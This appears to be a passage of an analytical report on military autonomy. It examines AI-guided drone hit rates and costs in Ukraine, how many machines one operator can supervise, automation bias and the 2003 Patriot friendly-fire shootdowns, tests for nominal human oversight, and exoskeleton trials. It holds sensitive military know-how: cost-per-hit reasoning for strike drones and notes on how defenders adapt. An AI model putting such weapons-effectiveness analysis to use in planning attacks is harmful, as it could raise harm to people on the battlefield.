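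These figures come from Bondar's interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. People from several organisations agreed that the rates were correct, so the figures are a fair summary of what informed people believed. But the study does not present a log of sorties, and its interviewees included companies that sell guidance systems. Because the interviewees talk to one another, their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent records would be.

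Success is loosely defined. Ukrainian forces expected a guided drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", meaning it would probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point. The VGI-9, for example, may disable a tank without destroying it, according to CSIS. A skilled pilot flying by hand might place the charge better, so counting only hits could favour the guided drone.

The study's figures are also not entirely consistent. It describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but a rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold. The baseline also varies with the pilot. Ordinary missions with cheap drones succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Guidance can therefore help a force of hurriedly trained pilots much more than a small team of experts.

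### What a hit costs

If each drone independently has the same chance *p* of hitting, a hit takes 1/*p* drones on average, so the average cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by *p*. Suppose a plain drone costs $500, roughly what Jajcay's sorties cost in materiel, and a guidance module adds $50. CSIS prices The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100.

| Drone | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
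|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, $500 | 15% | 6.7 | About $3,300 |
| Guided, $550 | 75% | 1.3 | About $730 |
| Guided, $550 | 40% | 2.5 | About $1,375 |

If the true hit rate with guidance is 40 per cent, about half of what the interviewees believed, the cost per hit still falls by nearly 60 per cent. The module is cheap enough that a rise in the hit rate from 15 to 16.5 per cent covers its cost. It can therefore be worth buying even if the CSIS figures are too high.

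The saving in time may matter more than the saving in money. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from request to impact in the best conditions. At that pace, 6.7 consecutive attempts take about 100 minutes, by which time a truck may well have left, while 1.3 attempts take about 20. Guidance may also free the pilot to watch a second drone, a benefit that the cost per hit does not include.

However, the assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful. If there is a jammer beside the target, later unguided drones will probably fail for the same reason as the first. The formula therefore underestimates both the number of unguided drones needed to hit a well-protected target and the value of guidance there. Against an unprotected target, guidance adds less than it does on average.

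### One crew's records

The statistics Jajcay kept on the team's sorties give a very different baseline. Jajcay doesn't mention any AI guidance and reports a hit on 43 per cent of sorties. The definition of a hit was stricter than CSIS's, since the drone had to reach the intended target, hit it and explode. At $500 a sortie, that is about $1,160 per hit. A guided drone with a true hit rate of 40 per cent would hit slightly less often than this crew did.

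The rate depends on which missions and drones are counted. The 43 per cent figure excludes missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. About a quarter of the drones also had a fault that prevented take-off, so the rate per drone delivered was nearer 32 per cent. The CSIS study does not give this much detail about what was counted in any of its interviewees' figures.

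Jajcay's breakdown of failures also gives a rough idea of how much guidance could achieve. Enemy jamming ended 31 per cent of sorties, Ukrainian jamming about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 per cent. In about another 10 per cent, the drone reached the target but the warhead failed to explode. If guidance had saved every drone lost to jamming or interference, and their warheads had failed at the same rate as the others, the hit rate would have risen to about 73 per cent.

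That agrees with the upper figure from CSIS, but it is close to the maximum, because guidance cannot help a drone that loses its link before anyone has found a target. For this crew, it is also a gain of 1.7 times rather than five. The 70 to 80 per cent figure is therefore plausible under good conditions, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on who was flying before.

Jajcay's larger complaint was about the choice of targets. Most sorties were second strikes on something that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit, and a mortar shell costs under $100. Less than 10 per cent of missions were successful strikes that only a first-person-view drone could have made, an average of more than $5,000 per such strike. Better guidance would raise the number of hits, but it would not make commanders choose targets that need a first-person-view drone.

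### From short-range drones to the Hornet

Guidance was rare when CSIS made its estimate. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million it contracted for that year. The best units may well have received guidance first, which would make it look more effective than it was. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* put the resulting rise in killing power at twelve-fold. That figure is too high, because if half of a fixed number of drones become four times as likely to hit, total hits rise by a factor of 2.5.

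The technology has since spread widely. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones. Axe thinks Jajcay was right to be disillusioned at the time, but says terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold this year. This is good evidence of adoption but weak evidence of performance, because strikes would also rise tenfold if Ukraine launched ten times as many guided drones.

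The Hornet, a loitering munition made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, shows the new scale of drone use. Ukraine used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026, most with AI guidance and targeting, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), published by Janes. The Hornet weighs about 15 kilograms, cruises at 100 to 120 km/h and carries a warhead of up to 5 kilograms. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026) puts its production cost at under $10,000, so 10,000 Hornets would cost less than $100 million to produce.

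The figure comes from a single unnamed defence source and counts Hornets used, not targets hit. Rozouvan also cites a Russian security source who told the state agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly pre-programmed routes, while some aimed at high-value targets remain under active control. If so, a simple comparison of pre-programmed and piloted drones would be misleading, because the piloted ones would be attacking more important and probably better-defended targets.

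Remote pilots, rather than AI, account for some middle strikes. Pilots anywhere in Ukraine can fly the Zozulia, a drone the size of a small car, over satellite internet, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026). One crew member praised the new drones for carrying bigger bombs and not losing signal, both of which are possible in a remotely piloted drone.

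### Effects on Russian supply lines

Independent counts of strikes are much smaller than the number of drones launched. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Український тиждень's *Як українські дрони душать логістику Росії та що це означає для фронту* (2026) puts confirmed mid-range strikes of all kinds at more than a thousand in a year. These counts are a better guide to results than launches are, but dividing them by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the periods differ and analysts miss many strikes.

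Drone strikes seem to have disrupted Russian supply. Horowitz and colleagues report that some roads Russia had used since 2022 have become unusable, and that strikes on radar and jamming sites have made it easier for other drones to get through. Drones have also dropped mines on a highway in occupied southern Ukraine, which led to travel restrictions in May. Such attacks can hurt a force without destroying many trucks if drivers have to travel at night, take longer routes or wait for an escort, and a count of destroyed vehicles doesn't include those delays.

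The Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russian nor Ukrainian drones could destroy a bridge or a highway, because their warheads were too small. Ukraine used heavier guided rockets to cut the crossings near Kherson in 2022.

The strikes' effect on the front line is harder to measure. According to RSIS, Russia suffered a net loss of territory in May 2026, its first monthly loss in years, after several months in which its advance had slowed while the drone campaign grew. The timing is consistent with the strikes having an effect, but other things were changing too. Ukraine retook 78 square miles over five days in February, and its defence minister did not announce the "Logistics Lockdown" programme of expanded middle strikes until May. In RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst gives some credit to better use of drones but much more to the way Ukraine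 now combines drones, infantry and artillery.

Other popular statistics have the same weakness. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, about drones' share of battlefield strikes. The share shows how heavily Ukraine relies on drones, but it would be just as high if each drone performed badly and the army had few shells.

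### Unmanned vehicles on the ground

A tracked ground robot that takes ammunition forward or brings a wounded soldier back is slow and easily damaged, but it spares people a trip through an area that drones watch constantly. The relevant measures of this gain are the share of trips completed and the number of soldiers who did not have to make them, rather than the hit rate.

In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. According to CSIS, dozens of ground vehicles, some with machine guns, cleared mines and fired directly at the positions while first-person-view drones supported them from the air. The attack destroyed the positions, and the surviving machines returned behind Ukrainian lines.

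Operators steered all of these machines remotely, so the attack is evidence for unmanned warfare but not for autonomy. A single success also doesn't show how often such attacks fail. At the time, CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to develop autonomous navigation for ground vehicles. Navigation is harder on the ground than in the air because a ground vehicle has to deal with mud, craters, rubble and wire for the whole journey, while a drone meets few obstacles between its launch site and its target.

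Such operations have since grown. By the summer of 2026 Ukraine was combining air and ground drones to recapture territory while risking fewer people, according to Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026). Fedorov has called for a new "Army of Robots". Judging what autonomy contributes would require knowing how many of these vehicles an operator still steers, and how many people it takes to launch, repair and recover each one.

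### Long-range drones and air defence

The results look much worse where the enemy can shoot drones down. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) found that fewer than 10 per cent of the munitions in Ukraine's long-range strikes reached a target, and fewer still had an effect. In a typical attack on a defended site, Ukraine launched 100 to 150 drones costing $20,000 to $80,000 each. About ten arrived, and their small warheads often did negligible damage. Ukraine therefore spent roughly $200,000 to $1.2 million on drones for each one that arrived.

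Ukraine's armed forces supplied these data, and a military has little reason to invent such poor results for its own weapons, so the data are more credible than most figures on drones. They also show that autonomy, in the form of terrain matching, gets long-range drones through a belt of Russian jamming some 60 kilometres deep along the border but doesn't protect them from missiles.

Attack drones can be worth the money even when few reach their targets. Plichta studied Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025 in the *RUSI Journal* and concluded that they imposed severe costs on Russia despite their vulnerability. Oil refineries burn easily, so one small warhead can cause damage worth far more than the whole salvo. Russia also uses up ammunition on every drone it shoots down, and RUSI found that it was firing interceptors faster than it could make them.

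The same difficulty applies to Russian drones. Ukraine's General Staff says its defences shoot down nearly 60 per cent of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones on average, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. Some of the rest will have crashed or missed their targets, so the share shot down does not show how many hit. Defenders count the drones they shoot down while attackers count those that arrive, and each side has an interest in making its own figure look good.

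### How quickly the enemy adapts

A weapon's hit rate applies only to the period in which it was measured. RUSI's clearest example is the guided rocket that Ukraine began firing in mid-2022. Close to 70 per cent hit their targets that year, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 per cent in 2025, as Russian crews learned to track and intercept them. The expected number of rockets per hit rose from 1.4 to 12.5, although the rocket still worked. RUSI says Ukraine can raise the rate again with good intelligence, jamming and the right mix of weapons, but this takes time and rules out many targets.

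The Hornet may be at an early point on a similar curve. In July 2026 RSIS called drones with AI guidance immune to jamming. By October a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Alex" was writing that Russian forces had found ways to partly counter the Hornet, according to УНІАН's *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*. The officer also mentioned problems with Starlink, on which the Hornet relies. A drone immune to jamming is still vulnerable to guns, interceptor drones, nets over the road, smoke and decoys.

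The Atlantic Council also saw signs of Russian adaptation in mid-2026 and said Ukraine's advantage would not last indefinitely. The Kyiv Independent found that middle-strike units were still wearing down Russian forces in the south in September. Russia is fielding its own autonomous drones, as Bondar has documented, so part of the gain will cancel out. A buyer in another country who expects a 75 per cent hit rate is relying on an estimate from early 2025, based on the defences of that time, for a weapon that may not see combat for years.

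### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would give the same crews both guided and unguided drones and choose between them at random for each mission, so that neither kind consistently got the better pilots or easier targets. It would count every drone issued, including those that never took off. Someone who did not know which kind had flown would review the footage and record separately whether the drone reached the target, whether the warhead exploded, whether the strike disabled the target, and whether it hit something else instead.

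Autonomous guidance should be compared with the alternatives. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are also immune to jamming, but when Jajcay wrote, they cost about twice as much as radio-controlled ones and operators found them harder to fly. If guidance gives a hit rate of 40 per cent, a $1,000 cable drone would match its cost per hit by hitting 73 per cent of the time. If guidance gives 75 per cent, the cable drone could not match it even if it hit every time. For targets within mortar range, the comparison should include a mortar.

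Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology accelerator Brave1 have tested different guided drones on the same task. According to Defense Daily, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it. The shared task makes the results comparable across designs, but combat records are still necessary because a test range cannot reproduce an enemy who changes tactics every few months.

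About fifty sorties with each kind of drone would usually be enough to tell a hit rate of 40 per cent from one of 15 per cent, and the hundred drones would cost a little over $50,000. Ukraine built 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, so it could afford to repeat the comparison every few months in several sectors of the front and measure how fast the advantage was shrinking.

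## Working out how many machines one person can supervise

In principle, a pilot whose drone can finish an attack alone has time to look after another. The pilot's job then changes from steering to supervisory control, which means setting goals for the machines, watching their progress and intervening when necessary. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed Anduril's unmanned YFQ-44A jet in this way. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the jet's software worked out how to carry them out. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively is called the fan-out, and a force that overestimates it will field machines that nobody is properly supervising.

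### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), which is how long it can work before someone has to attend to it. Interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, worked out an equation relating the number of robots to how long each stays active and how long an interaction lasts. Its usual form is:

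FO = NT/IT + 1

While one machine works alone for NT seconds, the operator can attend to NT/IT others in turn, spending IT seconds on each. Counting the first machine as well, the fan-out is NT/IT + 1. If NT is 120 seconds and IT is 20 seconds, the operator can attend to six others, so the fan-out is 7.

If each intervention also involves 20 seconds of waiting, perhaps for a video feed to load, it takes 40 seconds in total and the fan-out falls to 120/40 + 1 = 4. The operator can now supervise three fewer machines, although the software flying them is the same. A manufacturer's figure for how long a drone can fly unattended is therefore of little use for planning staffing unless the buyer also knows how long each intervention takes over a real radio link.

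Even the figure of 7 is a maximum. Each machine needs 20 seconds of attention in every 140, so seven machines take up all of the operator's time. That works only if they need help one after another at even intervals. If two need help at once, one has to wait. With five machines, the operator is busy 71 per cent of the time and can cope with some overlap. Overlap is likely in combat, because a single jammer or ambush can affect several machines together.

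The formula also leaves out the quality of the operator's decisions. It treats sending a vehicle around a fallen tree as the same kind of intervention as judging whether the people beside a truck are soldiers. It omits fatigue, the effort of switching between machines and the operator's other duties. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, note that the limit varies too much with the task, the interface and the machines' behaviour for any universal number to be practical.

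Neglect time mixes how long a machine can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separated the two and found in an experiment that the two most common models both overestimated fan-out. If a machine can work alone for 120 seconds but its operator trusts it for only 60, the operator will check it too often and manage 60/20 + 1 = 4 machines instead of 7. An operator who trusts it for 240 seconds will leave it stuck for two minutes.

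One person can supervise more machines by giving orders to groups of them. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found across three experiments that group control was necessary for large teams but made it harder to observe and direct any single machine. This difficulty may be acceptable for drones mapping a town, but it is much less acceptable for armed drones, since the operator may need to stop one that is about to hit the wrong vehicle.

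### Why more autonomy can worsen human performance

According to the formula, the easiest way to increase fan-out is to build machines that need less attention. If NT rises to ten minutes, the formula gives 31 machines per person, but that person would look at each machine for only 20 seconds about every ten minutes and would know little about what it did in between.

*Autonomous Horizons* (U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, 2015), which draws on four decades of research, reports that automation makes people less aware of the situation and that they perform worse when they have to step in. They first need to work out what is going on, which lengthens the intervention. If working that out takes 40 seconds, the fan-out of 31 falls to 11.

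During long quiet periods, a supervisor may miss an important alarm because people are bad at watching for events that rarely happen. Supervisors who seldom intervene also get little practice, so their skills decay. They are then out of practice when the software meets a case it cannot handle, which is usually a hard one.

Automation can also add work when people are already busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe an aircraft's flight computer that saves the crew effort during the quiet cruise. If air traffic control changes the runway, the crew has to reprogram the computer in the last minutes of descent, when they are busiest.

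Armies are nevertheless planning for far fewer people per machine. *Human Autonomy Teaming & the Information for Mixed Squads Laboratory* (Lane and Rexwinkle, 2023), a set of slides from the US Army's research laboratory, lists four crew members for each Abrams tank and less than one per vehicle in the next generation. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues cite simulation studies in which soldiers' main tasks, such as using the radio and guarding against nearby threats, severely limited their ability to supervise even one unmanned vehicle. Those studies are about twenty years old and the vehicles have improved since, but soldiers still have to do these other tasks.

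### Shifting tasks according to the operator's load

Adaptive automation is meant to avoid both overload and boredom by giving tasks to software only when the operator is struggling. Parasuraman and colleagues report an experiment with a simulated reconnaissance mission. Each participant identified targets from a drone's camera, rerouted a ground robot when it met an obstacle, answered messages and watched a map for changes to its icons.

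The participants worked under three conditions. In one, they did everything themselves. In another, software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission. In the third, the adaptive condition, software took it over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants noticed more changes and reported less workload with either kind of automation than with none, and they noticed the most changes with the adaptive kind. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with military air traffic controllers, a tool that suggested descent paths reduced their workload more when it came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time.

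These simulation results are encouraging, but the method is slow. Performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show that someone is struggling, and by then the crisis may be over. Heart rate or brain signals could reveal the problem sooner, though in 2007 nobody had shown that such sensors were reliable in the field. Software that takes over without warning can also confuse the operator, while asking the operator to decide adds another task. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that at first the software should either ask permission or announce that it will take over unless the operator objects.

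The experiment also automated the task that a force may most want to leave to a person. If the force wants people to make judgments about targets, software should take over route planning and routine messages first.

### One person and a hundred robots

The most ambitious test of fan-out comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied its final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* In the exercise, a "swarm commander" wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small drones and ground robots around a mock town. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

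The commander gave orders, such as to survey a certain building, rather than steering the vehicles. Software chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm used these to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale where 60 or more meant overload.

Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable workload estimates (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range. But workload was very uneven. On the day distinguished visitors came, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16.2 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Dividing that time equally among the 74 real vehicles deployed would have given each one 28 seconds of attention. The longest continuous overload came shortly afterwards and lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to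 work out which vehicles were still active and which needed new batteries.

The low average probably understates the difficulty for an ordinary soldier. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped develop the system over four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and ran the software that assigned vehicles. The headset also could not track eye movements, so the team had to estimate visual workload with a model, and one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job.

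The targets were also easy to identify. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots only had to look up each tag's code. The commander never had to decide whether a blurred figure was a soldier, so the trial is good evidence that one expert can send out and redirect about a hundred robots, but not that one person can judge a hundred possible attacks.

Swarms also change size as machines crash or arrive. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. After the number of drones fell slightly, workload tended to stay higher than for people who had watched the smaller number all along. After a small increase, it tended to be the same or lower. This pattern disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but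 accuracy fell when the swarm grew that much and improved when it shrank that much.

The effects were modest, and the task was much simpler than commanding a swarm. Hunt and colleagues say the results support their prediction that bigger jumps would move workload further from its baseline, but the differences in workload got smaller. Their advice to add machines a few at a time is still sensible. Their other suggestion, using a large change to "shock" operators out of lingering workload, needs much better evidence before anyone tries it in combat.

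### Unmanned wingmen in late 2026

A fighter pilot has a harder job than the OFFSET commanders because the pilot also has to fly and survive. The US Air Force has ordered two kinds of unmanned wingman, the FQ-42 and the FQ-44, under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. Chip.pl's *Wystarczyło wydać rozkaz. Pilot myśliwca zrobił coś wyjątkowego z wojskowym dronem* (2026) calculates that two such drones could raise the number of medium-range missiles available to an F-22 from six to 14.

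The Air Force has not made clear how many drones each pilot will direct. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported on 2 December that past proposals ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned that the service could overwhelm people with data once it connects everything.

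By the fan-out arithmetic, these proposals differ considerably in how long each drone must operate alone. Suppose flying and fighting take 60 per cent of a pilot's attention and each intervention lasts 20 seconds. With three drones, each would operate alone for a little over two minutes between interventions; with eight, for more than six. The 60 per cent is only an assumption, and in a dogfight the real share could approach 100. The drones would therefore need to be able to continue safely when the pilot has no attention to spare.

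The October flight involved one F-22 and one drone, so it does not show how many drones one pilot can supervise. Chip.pl points out that the Air Force did not publish how often the pilot intervened or how much each extra drone would add to the workload. Larger exercises could provide those figures. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that Exercise Emerald Flag would test the drones alongside crewed aircraft.

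### Evidence on automation bias

A supervisor with enough time may still accept whatever the machine suggests. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this automation bias in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

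Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly or fully obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from a source presented as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, and its source had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it.

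People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people who know a little about AI feel that they understand it but have not learned its limits. If they are right, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to defer to the machine, so training should include examples of it failing.

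People also switched more often when the task was harder or the source had been well tested, and less often when they had done well during practice. They trusted a well-tested human more than a well-tested algorithm, but they trusted an algorithm still in testing more than a human still in training.

However, the experiment's main measure counts every switch, including switches to correct advice, so it shows how much people rely on AI but not how often relying on it makes them wrong. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little for a simple identification task, but a trained crew under fire may behave differently.

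An older experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described by Parasuraman and colleagues, measured the errors directly. Participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit on a simulated battlefield and chose a friendly unit to attack it. Software gave some of them only relevant information, such as distances. It gave others a recommendation, either as a ranked list, the top three options or a single best choice. The software was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time.

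Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, and showing only the single best choice improved accuracy most. But when a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply in all three forms, which did not happen to people who received only information and weighed the options themselves. Accuracy fell further with the software that was right 80 per cent of the time, because people had fewer reasons to doubt it. Improving a targeting program can therefore reduce its total errors while making the operator less likely to catch those that remain. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that software should do as much of the information gathering and analysis as possible, but leave people a real part in lethal decisions.

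### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can track, identify and engage targets largely by itself while its crew supervises. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both people aboard. Two days later another battery locked on to an American F-16, and the following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, according to SpaceNews and Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft.

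The crews were there partly to prevent such mistakes, but the Army had set up the system in a way that made a veto unlikely. Planners expected heavy missile attacks that would leave only seconds to respond, so they set the batteries to be highly automated. According to MIT Technology Review, a Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, found that the operators were "trained to trust the system's software". But Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles, and its aircraft never counterattacked. Almost everything else in the sky was friendly, so crews should have been more suspicious of any report of an enemy.

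Automation bias is only part of the explanation. Patriot's tracking also misclassified the aircraft, and the system for telling friend from foe did not correct the mistake. A crew that doubted the warning would have needed another source of information to check it against, and could not have found one in seconds. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* distinguishes causes in the user, the technical design and the organisation, and Patriot had all three.

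*Machine Failing* (2024), which uses Patriot as one of four cases, puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. This explanation and overtrust can both be true, but telling crews to be more sceptical will not repair software that misidentifies aircraft. The Army laboratory addressed both problems, recommending more expert crews and automation that gave operators effective control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. During the war, commanders took the quicker step of barring crews from using the fully automatic mode.

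### Signs that supervision has become nominal

A force can check whether its supervisors are really supervising before a shootdown happens. The easiest measure to record is how long they take to approve each suggestion. The force can compare this with the time a careful operator needs to look at the image, check for civilians and confirm that no friendly forces are nearby. If that takes 15 seconds and most approvals take three, the operators are not making those checks. It is also a bad sign if they approve unclear cases as fast as obvious ones.

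The override rate, the share of suggestions that operators reject, is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of the software's errors. A rate of 2 per cent could reflect excellent software or an operator who has stopped paying attention. If a later review finds that 10 of 100 suggestions were wrong and the operator rejected only two, the operator accepted at least eight wrong ones. A rising override rate may mean that the software is getting worse or that operators no longer trust it.

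The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the operator catches. The Rovira experiment did essentially this by deliberately giving people wrong recommendations. In a military unit the planted errors should be rare and unannounced, because operators who expect a mistake every few minutes will be more alert than usual. Some should come at the end of a long shift. All of them should be planted in a simulator or a recorded feed that cannot fire a weapon, because missing a false target in a live operation could get someone killed.

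A test with only a few planted errors shows little, because an operator who catches ten out of ten could still be missing up to about a quarter of all errors, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Catching thirty out of thirty lowers that limit to about 10 per cent. The unit can then repeat the test with more machines per operator. The number of machines at which operators start to miss more errors is a better estimate of fan-out than the formula gives.

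## Judging exoskeletons, headsets and aiming aids

A soldier who supervises drones also has to walk to the position, see in the dark and sometimes shoot. Armies are buying exoskeletons to help soldiers carry loads, mixed-reality headsets to show them more of the battlefield, and computer-aided sights to help them hit small moving targets. These devices are easier to test than a brain implant because soldiers can take them off and do the same task with and without them.

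### What an exoskeleton does

Military personnel sometimes carry more than 80 per cent of their own body weight. Long marches under load cause blisters, stress fractures, back strains and knee pain, according to *A biologically-inspired multi-joint soft exosuit that can reduce the energy cost*. An exoskeleton is a worn structure that does some of the wearer's physical work. Some have a rigid frame that transfers part of the load to the ground, bypassing the legs. Others apply a turning force at the hip, knee or ankle, so the muscles there do less work. A powered exoskeleton uses motors and a battery, while an unpowered one relies on springs or the frame alone.

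The usual measure of the benefit is metabolic cost, the energy the body uses to walk. Researchers put a mask on the walker, measure the oxygen used and the carbon dioxide breathed out, and convert these into watts. They often subtract the cost of standing still and divide by body weight, which gives the net cost in watts per kilogram. *A Rigid-Flexible Coupled Lower Limb Exoskeleton for Enhancing Load-Bearing Ambulation* (2025) gives these averages for people carrying 15 kilograms:

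| Condition | Net metabolic cost | Change from no exoskeleton |
|---|---|---|
| No exoskeleton | 5.18 W/kg | – |
| Exoskeleton on, power off | 4.74 W/kg | 8% lower |
| Exoskeleton on, power on | 4.06 W/kg | 22% lower |

With the power off, this device's frame carried enough of the load to more than make up for its own weight. It reduced the wearer's energy use by 8.4 per cent, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the standard error is 2.7 percentage points. The motors cut the remaining energy use by another 14 per cent.

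Subtracting the energy used in standing also makes the percentages larger. If standing still uses 1.5 W/kg, the powered exoskeleton saves 22 per cent of the walker's net energy use but only 17 per cent of the total. A buyer comparing two devices needs to know which figure each manufacturer is quoting.

### The penalty for the device's own weight

Most exoskeletons make walking harder when they are unpowered. *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking* reports that each extra kilogram at the waist or back raises metabolic cost by about 2 per cent, and by more if it sits further from the body's centre of gravity. A battery on a belt therefore adds less to the effort of walking than a motor of the same weight on the ankle. The same paper reports that the largest reductions in metabolic cost in earlier work on loaded walking were 22 per cent compared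 with wearing the device unassisted, but 15 per cent compared with not wearing it. If both figures describe one device, wearing it without assistance raised the metabolic cost of walking by about 9 per cent.

Suppose an exoskeleton weighs 3 kilograms, all at the waist, which adds 6 per cent to the cost of walking. Its motors then save 10 per cent of that higher cost:

1.06 × 0.90 = 0.954

The soldier saves 4.6 per cent, not 10. Taking 2.3 kilograms out of the pack would have about the same effect.

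Once the battery runs out, the soldier still carries the device's 3 kilograms and uses 6 per cent more energy than without it. The motors have to run for at least 57 per cent of the march for the soldier to use no more energy overall than without the device. Spare batteries would extend the assistance, but 2 kilograms of them would raise the extra energy used to carry the weight to 10 per cent and cut the net saving to 1 per cent.

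It makes sense for engineers to compare a device switched on with the same device switched off, because this isolates what the motors contribute. *Metabolic cost of walking with electromechanical ankle exoskeletons under proportional myoelectric control* compares six studies of ankle exoskeletons in this way. But an army deciding whether to use exoskeletons needs to compare soldiers wearing them with soldiers wearing no device.

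### From the treadmill to a march

Metabolic measurements work best when someone walks at a steady pace for several minutes, which is easiest on a treadmill. Mooney, Rouse and Herr (2014), in *Autonomous exoskeleton reduces metabolic cost of human walking during load carriage*, tested a battery-powered ankle exoskeleton on seven people. The participants wore a 23-kilogram vest and walked on a smooth, level treadmill at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk pace.

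Sefton, Neal and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of a commercial lower extremity exoskeleton on metabolic load*, set a task closer to a soldier's. On a treadmill that changed speed and tilted by up to 15 per cent, five men and four women carried a rucksack weighing 30 per cent of their body weight until they were exhausted. The room was at 26.7°C and 50 per cent humidity. Each volunteer did the test with and without a powered ankle exoskeleton, in random order, so differences in fitness could not distort the comparison.

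Two weaknesses are hard to avoid in such a trial. With nine people, only a large effect will stand out from ordinary variation. The volunteers also know whether they are wearing the device, and those who expect it to help may keep walking longer. Such expectations are less likely to affect oxygen use than time to exhaustion or a rating of effort.

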